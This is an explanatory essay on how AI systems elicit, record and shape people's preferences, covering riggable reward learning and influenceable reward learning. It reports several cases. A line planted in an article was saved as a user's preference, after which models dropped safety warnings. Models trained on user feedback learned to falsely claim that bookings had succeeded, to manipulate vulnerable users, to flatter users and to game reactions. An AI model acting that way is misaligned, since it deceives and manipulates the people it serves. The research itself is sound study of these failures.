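Developers can also replace annotators with language models that compare replies. Wu told fifteen such models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, since their real answer was still in the conversation. But when a user correctly stated the model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. Newer models have replaced those fifteen, and some weaknesses have faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly change their verdicts when the two replies swap places. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, found that judges still give way under pressure. They changed their verdicts 25–71% of the time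 when they met scripted objections, and 62–91% of the time when another model tailored its arguments to them. Where a correct answer was known, the changes mostly led away from it. Meta's researchers selected cases on which judges were likely to be unsure, so the rates for clear cases are probably lower. A developer who collects a single verdict without arguing won't trigger the problem.

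## AI assistants that interview users and restate their wishes

An assistant that plans one person's holiday can't average over many people's answers as a reward model does, and it often works from its own version of what that person told it. It may summarise what the user said, save a note for later, or write out the user's opinion in full. Each time, it can mistakenly attribute to the user something they never said, as the experimenters in Lund did deliberately with glue and trick jars.

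### Summaries, profiles and drafts

A faulty summary is the easiest error to catch because the user sees it straight away, and some systems ask the user to check it. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes a procedure in which GPT-4 lists the preferences a person mentioned in a conversation, and the person confirms that each is correct and none is missing. This only works if people catch the errors. In the online experiment that Vogel reports, people who were looking for swapped faces still missed about a quarter of them.

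Users may never look at the profile an assistant stores about them. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five language models on 100 everyday questions, changing only what the model remembered about the user. In one test, during a scripted chat about something else, such as organising a garage, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models saved this in 78% to 100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna's note began, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". This turns one remark into a lasting trait, though it isn't exactly false. GLM-5.3 Flash made a clearer mistake when the user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. In 45% of cases, it noted that the user liked brevity in general.

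The most serious errors came from an article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this line as the user's own preference every time. One of Gemini's notes read, "Prefers very short answers and does not want warnings, caveats or extra details." Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's omitted at least one critical point, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning", with no warning about carbon monoxide. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave much the same answers with or without the line, so the mistake is avoidable.

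The planted note resembles a swapped answer because the record contains a preference the user never stated. But Cahyono's users were scripts, so the experiment can't show whether real people would object or come to prefer short answers. Real people would also have little to object to, because almost none of the answers that left something out after the note was planted gave any sign of it.

Unlike a summary, a drafted opinion adds reasons and tone that the user didn't supply. The user can read it before signing, and experiments have tested how carefully people do so.

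An assistant can also influence a user through its choice of questions and options, without misreporting anything (claim 3). *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot that interviews people about software they want built. In one question, it asked whether the software should track stock, warn when stock was low, or even manage orders from suppliers. A shop owner who had never thought about supplier orders might say yes, and might never mention a problem that wasn't on the list. The record of this conversation would be accurate, so asking the owner to confirm it would not reveal the influence.

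### How a language model interviews a user

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes so that it could later make decisions on their behalf. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: choosing online articles to read, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or setting rules for valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions (such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why), asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. The remaining participants wrote a description of their preferences or, in the article task, labelled existing examples.

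GPT-4 then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each of a set of new cases. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved during the interview and how quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three tasks, although the difference in the bread task could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description.

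Some written descriptions did not predict well what people later chose. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Li and colleagues suggest that users may not clearly understand their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by writing prompts. As few as two choices predicted as well as a prompt, yet people often picked the less accurate method.

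### Why a good prediction can't show where the preference came from

The scoring method compares a model's predictions with what the same person says after the interview. If the interview created a preference, the model would get credit for predicting it.

Suppose a model asks 100 people whether they like reading about fusion cooking, and half say yes. Later they each decide whether to read an article about it. In one case, everyone had a view beforehand, and 80 of them choose in line with what they told the model. In the other, nobody had a view and everyone answered at random, but 80 people stick to their answer because they remember giving it. A model that expects people to follow their earlier answer 80% of the time will earn the same average score in both cases:

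0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had influenced people. For each test question, they compared the share of interviewed people who said yes with the share among people who had only written a description. The shares were similar, so they concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences. But this check could detect influence only if the interviews moved answers mostly in the same direction. In the example above, half of the people say yes whether the interview revealed their preferences or created them. With 20 to 30 people for each method and task, the check could also easily have missed a modest shift in one direction. Writing a description may itself have affected the comparison group's answers.

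A better test would be to ask people about some of the cases before the interview and randomly choose which subjects the interview covers. If their answers changed more on those subjects than on the others, the interview would be the likely cause. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with a language model as the interviewer.

Later studies have mostly improved the questions but still assume that users already have a preference. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to ask questions that help it reconstruct a "true user profile". *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combined a language model with a statistical method for choosing the next question, and tested it on simulated investors. Simulated investors can be given fixed preferences, so such a test is useful for comparing how efficiently systems ask questions, but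 it does not measure how the questions affect people.

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) studied thirty real people, who rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and talked about their tastes with an interviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system's predictions for 45 of the photographs were off by an average of 0.55 points, a smaller error than the participants made in matching their own earlier ratings when they rated photographs again after an interval. The interview may have added little, since an image model that learned from the ratings without it was off by 0.56.

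Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given time better than the person's future self. But an AI could match someone's first rating of a photograph more closely than their second rating does without knowing anything about the person that they don't know themselves. If each rating is a stable taste plus a random error of typical size σ, two ratings of the same photograph will typically differ by √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. A system that knew the stable taste exactly would typically miss the first rating by only σ, so even a system well short of perfect could do better than the second rating.

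Other researchers accept that an interview helps to form preferences and want assistants to do this well. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out that people who have never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a boot, can't say which depth they prefer. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and nobody could answer every question directly. Participants who were unsure could ask for examples, after which they stated a preference 85% of the time, or for a technical explanation, after which they did so 75% of the time. However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference. They didn't test whether different examples would have produced different answers, or whether participants still agreed with their answers later.

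The researchers also built a shopping benchmark in which a simulated user learns what they want as the assistant explains the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all their preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. This shows that assistants are bad at teaching users what to look for. However, each simulated user has a target item from the start, and every preference they form matches it. An assistant can fail to reveal a user's preference for a wool sweater but can't talk them into cotton, so what the benchmark calls construction is closer to discovery.

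The largest recent experiment on personalised assistants also leaves the question open. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. Most changes over the five days came from repeated use rather than personalisation, though the personalised versions did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Everyone completed the same survey beforehand, typically in 26 minutes, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. It also wasn't designed to test whether users became more like their profiles. Akbulut and colleagues say the effects of personalised models on how people see themselves are largely unexamined.

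### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

The best controlled evidence that AI-written text can change people's stated opinions comes from writing tools. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these participants were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's side. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a later survey. Technology Networks reports that most did not notice the assistant's bias. The researchers found a similar effect with a second topic.

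*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and some read a list of the same arguments before writing. People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the shift, though people may have paid less attention to a list.

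About 30% of the people who had the assistant never accepted a suggestion, and their attitudes shifted too. They aren't a random group, but people who reject every argument for standardised tests probably tend to oppose them, so this selection would more likely hide a shift than create one.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's attitudes did not change. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the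 researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the attitudes may have drifted back later.

A shift of nearly half a point is about 12% of the scale's full range. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, altered political answers moved by a similar proportion within minutes, but the causes may be different. A person using a writing assistant sees each suggestion appear and knows that the software wrote it, and nobody tells her that she said it earlier. She might also change her mind because she finds an argument convincing, and a swapped answer doesn't supply one. So the writing-assistant experiments show that people can underestimate the effect of an influence they see and are free to reject, but not that people accept false reports of their own views (claim 1) or that such reports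 change what they later prefer (claim 2).

To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of thinking of their own points, and developed the ideas in it. The writers felt in full control because they could edit everything. This fits Zaller and Feldman's model of survey answers, in which an opinion depends on which considerations come to mind.

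In the session records, topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for suggestions that writers had accepted directly. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written, so a writer who was about to discuss privacy would have been more likely to get a suggestion about it.

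### Drafts based on the user's own opinion

Most people who ask an assistant for a draft want it to express their own view. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well assistants do this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). They asked 1,501 people in the UK to rate their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, list their reasons and write a paragraph about each proposal. A model then wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

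The writers made edits in only 23% of cases, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. Other people, who did not know AI was involved, rated both versions on 100-point scales. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, although most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

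People's own paragraphs don't necessarily express their views more accurately than the AI's. Someone with a firm view may struggle to put it into words, and the AI changed how confident people seemed mostly when their own writing had sounded unsure. But the models also added the most when they had the least information. Across 20 scales, the model's paragraph differed from the person's own by an average of 10.5 points when the model saw only the agreement rating, and 4.8 when it rewrote the full paragraph. A rating doesn't include reasons or a tone, so the model had to supply them, and users usually left them in.

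Warnings also failed in a follow-up with 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a message about how AI changes writing, such as by making opinions seem more extreme. Those writers edited no more often than the others and liked the AI's version about as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no reliable effect either. The researchers then had the model write several drafts and chose the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This reduced the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen drafts were also less confident and less clear, and writers had liked those qualities in the earlier versions.

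This is closer to choice blindness than a biased autocomplete is, because users approved an altered version of their own opinion as theirs. But they knew the AI had written it, and they may have noticed the changes and judged them worth accepting. The study measured how other people saw the writers, so it doesn't show whether approving a more extreme paragraph made the writers themselves more extreme.

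### An experiment with false summaries

There appears to be no published experiment in which an assistant gives people a false version of their stated wishes and researchers then track what those people want. Wu's study of annotators is the nearest, but its participants judged replies to other people's questions, and Wu did not measure whether their preferences changed afterwards.

Such an experiment could combine an ordinary AI interview with the design that Strandberg and colleagues used:

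1. A week before the interview, participants rate eight everyday preferences from 0 to 100, such as early or late flights and guided or independent travel.
2. An assistant interviews them about all eight and ends with a summary. The software picks two of the eight at random and reverses them in the summary.
3. Participants can correct the summary before the assistant uses it.
4. They rate the same preferences again a few minutes later and after a month. They also make a real choice, such as between two travel vouchers, and try to recall what they originally told the assistant.

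Asking participants both to recall their answer and to rate again would separate those who had forgotten their answer from those who remembered it but now wanted something else. The main comparison should include every reversed preference, even those that participants corrected, to avoid the selection problem in the political experiments.

To measure the effect of the interview itself, one more group could be interviewed without getting a summary, and another could only fill in the ratings. If the interviewed group's preferences changed more, even in directions that cancelled out on average, the questions would have had an effect without any false report. Another group could see its original words next to each line of the summary, to test whether this helps people catch mistakes. A final group could get a summary that exaggerates two preferences without reversing them, say from 60 to 80.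 Exaggerations are probably closer to the errors assistants make, and harder to notice.

A rough calculation suggests that the basic experiment is feasible. Suppose that people's ratings typically change by about 25 points between sessions for unrelated reasons, and that a reversed summary moves the average by 5 points, about the size of the effect Strandberg and colleagues found after a week. With two reversed and six unaltered preferences per person, about 130 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing whether showing the original words halves the effect would take about 1,000 people in each group.

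## When a learning system gains by shaping the answers

According to Claim 4, a system that treats people's answers as fixed facts will go wrong. The errors described so far came from annotators, question wording and careless summaries, and nothing steered them towards answers that suited the system. That changes when a system chooses its own questions and is trained with rewards for satisfying the preferences people state. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so questions that produce the easy ones will earn more reward.

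### Asking when the goal is fixed

One well-known model of a helpful machine rules this problem out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Chance determines the human's goal at the start, and the goal stays the same throughout. Both players know how likely each possible goal is, but only the human knows the actual one. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal.

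This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In one example, the human can make two items, after which the robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Two paperclips would be worth slightly more to her than one of each (1.04 against 1). But by making one of each, she can show the robot that she values them almost equally. If it then makes 50 of each, the result is worth 50 to her, compared with 46.8 for 90 paperclips.

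Asking questions is harmless in this model because the answer affects only what the robot believes, not what earns the reward. Imagine an assistant planning a holiday for a woman who is equally likely to want a beach or a city. A beach holiday is worth 10 if that is what she wants, a city holiday is worth 6 if she wants that, and the wrong holiday is worth nothing. Without asking, the assistant should book the beach, for an average of 5. If she answers truthfully, asking raises the average to

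0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

The assistant can't gain by getting her to say "beach" when she wants a city, because the beach holiday would then earn nothing.

Even an assistant that shares the person's goal may sometimes do better by withholding information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* for games in which each side sees only part of the situation. If a person picks whatever looks best at the moment, her choice can reveal more when the assistant hides something. For instance, if it hides the prices of two hotels, her choice might show which one she likes better. This reason to hide information disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

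In recent models, the assistant still can't change the user's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round but fixes them all before play begins. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies how many questions a language model should ask when each one takes the user some effort, and assumes that every answer reveals a true preference.

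### Taking the answer as the truth

Now suppose that the wording affects the answer, as it often does in surveys. Question A mentions the warm sea, and people say "beach" 80% of the time. Question B mentions museums, and they say "beach" 30% of the time. The developers treat the answer as ground truth, so the assistant earns 10 for booking a beach holiday after hearing "beach" and 6 for booking a city holiday after hearing "city". On average, the two questions earn

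Question A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

Question B: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

Neither calculation includes what the woman wanted before she was asked. An assistant trained to earn as much as possible will learn to ask question A, even if she had been looking forward to a city. Nobody has to intend to manipulate her, and the assistant doesn't need a concept of manipulation. Training only has to try both questions and reinforce the one that scores higher.

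The advantage of question A is the difference it makes to the answers multiplied by the difference in what the answers are worth:

(0.8 − 0.3) × (10 − 6) = 2

If the wording made no difference, or if both holidays were worth the same, the advantage would be zero. A wording that shifted answers by only 5 percentage points would still give an advantage of 0.2 per conversation. One customer would never notice this, but training on millions of conversations could detect it.

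If a travel agency has printed question A on its form for years, 80% of its customers will also answer "beach." Its records are just as biased, and its customers may be no better served. But the agency didn't choose the question for what the answers earn, and nothing adjusts the wording to earn more. If city holidays became worth 12, question A would earn 10.4 and question B 11.4. The trained assistant would switch to question B, while the printed form would stay the same. The assistant could also learn to use different wordings for different customers.

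If the travel agency tests ten forms and keeps the one that leads to the highest satisfaction scores, it has optimised the questionnaire, just as software could. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also looked for wordings that improved their results, but the rules of their driving game gave them a standard to check the answers against, which the travel agency lacks.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

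*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines what goes wrong when a system learns its goal while pursuing it. The paper represents a goal as a reward function, R, which assigns a score to everything that might happen. A learning process is a rule that takes the full history of an interaction, h, and gives the probability of each reward function. "Believe the answer" is such a rule. After the woman says "beach", it gives the beach reward function a probability of 1.

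A learning process is riggable if the system's own behaviour can change the reward function it will learn on average. In the holiday example, the averages are

Question A: 0.8 R_beach + 0.2 R_city

Question B: 0.3 R_beach + 0.7 R_city

The average depends on what the system does, so the process is riggable. In an unriggable process, the average would be the same whatever the system did, at every point in the interaction.

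Being uninfluenceable is a stronger requirement. The correct goal must depend only on facts about the world, written μ, and the history may only provide evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a system can choose which evidence to collect but can't choose what the evidence will show on average. Some unriggable processes are still influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the program will reverse the goal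 and then lose on purpose.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested how riggable learning affects behaviour. Their simulated agent moves around a small grid and must learn whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. It learns the answer by visiting its mother or father, and each move subtracts 0.1 from its total. In one version, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It visits the mother, hears "banker", and then collects the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9, but under the learning rule, "banker" becomes the goal only after a parent says so.

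In another version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, the rule treats both careers as equally likely to be right, so taking the money counts for half of 10. The agent records a score of 4.9, although under the goal its parents would have given, its score would be −0.1. The incentive that leads a system to ask a loaded question can therefore also lead it to avoid asking when the likely answer would lower its score.

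A riggable system may even accept a loss that serves no possible goal. Suppose question A requires a tedious interview that takes 1 point off the value of either holiday. The assistant will still choose question A, because 8.2 is more than 7.2, even though the woman would have been better off without the interview whichever holiday she wanted.

### What an answer is evidence of

To make the holiday assistant uninfluenceable, its developers could go back to assuming that the woman has a fixed wish and treat her answer as a clue to it. The assistant would then need to know how people with each wish respond to each question. The 80% and 30% figures aren't enough to work this out, because all three possibilities in the table produce exactly those figures if half of the customers want a beach. The last two columns show the average value of the holiday, judged by what the customer really wanted,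 if the assistant makes the best use of the answer.

| Who says "beach" to question A | Who says "beach" to question B | Value of asking A | Value of asking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of those who want a beach, 70% of those who want a city | 55% and 5% | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 95% and 65% | 45% and 15% | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 80% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the first row, hearing "beach" after question A raises the probability that the woman wants a beach only from 50% to 56%, because most people give that answer whatever they want. After question B, the same answer raises it to 92%, so the assistant should ask question B. In the second row, it should ask question A. In the third, the answers contain no information, so it may as well book the beach without asking.

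The assistant can no longer rig anything in any of these cases, because the probability that she wants a beach is still 50% on average after either question. But the developers have to decide which row to believe, and they can't use a record of answers to do so, because all three rows predict the same record. Asking each customer both questions would help only if the developers also assumed something about how the two answers are related.

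The assumption is easy to overlook because it is part of how the model interprets behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game, what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, meaning what she would have done in every other situation. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested the effect of a wrong assumption by simulating people who were still finding out which options they liked. Assistants that correctly modelled how these people learned could usually help them, but assistants that assumed they already knew what they wanted and only occasionally slipped could leave them worse off than with no help.

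Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal is written on a piece of paper an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it is told instead to pursue the goal someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own note achieves nothing. In the same way, the holiday assistant could aim for the answer the woman would have given to question B, whatever it actually asks her.

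However, the developers could just as well have picked the answer to question A. Either choice stops the assistant from gaining by changing the wording, but neither shows that the chosen answer is what she wants. If she had no wish before anyone asked, her answer may not reveal any earlier fact, and the developers have to decide what to use instead. They also have to decide in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. That makes it hard to keep learning uninfluenceable and still be free to correct a system's goal later.

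### When the question changes the preference itself

Question A might instead make the woman really want a beach holiday. If it did, and she enjoyed the holiday as much as anyone who had wanted one from the start, the 10 points would not be a mistake.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases. At each step, the AI's action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions). Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person may judge the same event differently before and after the AI has influenced them. Someone has to decide which reward function the AI should maximise.

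In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more at +100. Suppose the AI maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three steps or more it will convert him. The original Bob would want the AI never to do this and the converted Bob would want it always to do so, so no policy is best for both.

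Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI might pursue:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards winning people over, whatever they thought earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and can still change people |
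| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the AI | Rules out helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
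| Privileged reward | One version of the person's, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Existing recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

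Using the person's initial judgement means the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please, but it can still fail. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry, changing his preferences as a side effect, and keep him there although he would now rate every further step at −10.

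Under ParetoUD, the AI may influence someone only if every version of the person they could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as evidence that caution alone makes the problem trivial, and that designers also need a way to judge which changes in preference are acceptable.

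Inaction is also hard to define for an assistant that has to ask something. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If the holiday assistant says nothing, the woman may book a trip through an advertisement that mentions the warm sea. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would.

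A shorter planning horizon is a partial remedy. If the AI plans only one step ahead, it counts only Bob's −100, so it doesn't influence him. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is permanent, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always leads to influence if the changed person gives higher ratings on average. But a short horizon can also make the AI ignore later harm. Clickbait brings in clicks now and loses the user's trust later, and an AI that plans only one step ahead will always choose it.

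*MONA* (2025) analyses a training method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. It proves that ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control every later state and reward, while this method creates an incentive to control only the current step. If asking a question and booking a holiday are separate steps, the assistant should no longer earn reward for question A from the later booking. But the incentive could return if the overseer approves of questions that tend to lead to successful bookings.

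### What systems learn from users' reactions

Experiments show that training can produce this kind of behaviour in language models. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Much like question A, that question moves the user towards a wish that the model can satisfy.

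In another setting, simulated users described harmful urges to a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, it learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety training barely changed this behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other models to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

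The researchers wrote the rules for these users' feedback, so the experiment shows what training does with exploitable feedback, not how much of it real users give. There was a similar trade-off in other simulations. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. Vote share in their simulated elections rose by 4.9%, and disinformation rose by 22.3%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still need to test AI influence under realistic conditions, which is difficult to do ethically.

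None of these experiments trained a model to interview people about their goals and then rewarded it for meeting the goals they stated. The clearest test would be to train two copies of an interviewer, one rewarded more for beach holidays and the other for city holidays. If the copies learned to ask different questions and their users ended up with different wishes, the difference in rewards would be the only possible cause.

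The evidence from real users comes from commercial products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on predictions of whether users would react to a message with a heart. They compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each. The version with the strongest training received 28% more hearts, a rise from only about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by 16%.

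People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained chatbot said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes to users who showed no sign of leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. It had learned to create the situation in which people give hearts, but the test doesn't show that it changed what anyone wanted.

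OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. One of several changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it days later.

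## What should count as a person's preference if asking changes it

To stop a system from shaping people's answers, developers have to decide which answer it should have learned instead. The Cold War survey shows why this is difficult. Support for letting communist reporters into the United States was 36 percentage points higher when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36 in 100 people would oppose the policy when asked about it first but support it when asked about Russia first.

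Suppose an assistant has to write to a woman's representative about what she wants, but asking her changes her preference. Economists, psychologists and philosophers would give the assistant very different advice.

### A stable preference under the noise

On one view, the woman has a single preference and one of her answers is a mistake. Economists who take this view try to work out what people would choose without such mistakes, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Plott also assumes that people have stable preferences, but under his discovered preference hypothesis they correct their early mistakes through practice.

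Some mistakes fit this description well. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* but accept it for energy bills. Competing companies sell the same energy under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. They presumably want to pay less, so it is reasonable to call this an error. The party loyalties that some Americans kept for decades are further support, because something about those people stayed the same across many differently worded questions.

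Energy tariffs, however, can be ranked correctly by price, regardless of anyone's opinion. Most preferences have no such standard. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but nothing shows whether the first is too high or the second too low.

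Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by faulty human psychology. Nobody has explained how this agent would arrive at its preferences. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this information doesn't settle how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, he may still feel drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes could therefore leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

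The woman's case is similar. In the earlier example she had four thoughts in favour of admitting the reporters and six against. With full attention she would have all ten in mind, and most would be against. But this count gives every thought the same weight. If the question about American reporters also makes fairness matter more to her, she could consider everything she knows and still reach different answers on different days.

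*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This avoids having to describe a perfect reasoner, but the assistant can't work out what to write from coherence alone. The woman's answers would fit together equally well whether she said yes both times or no both times.

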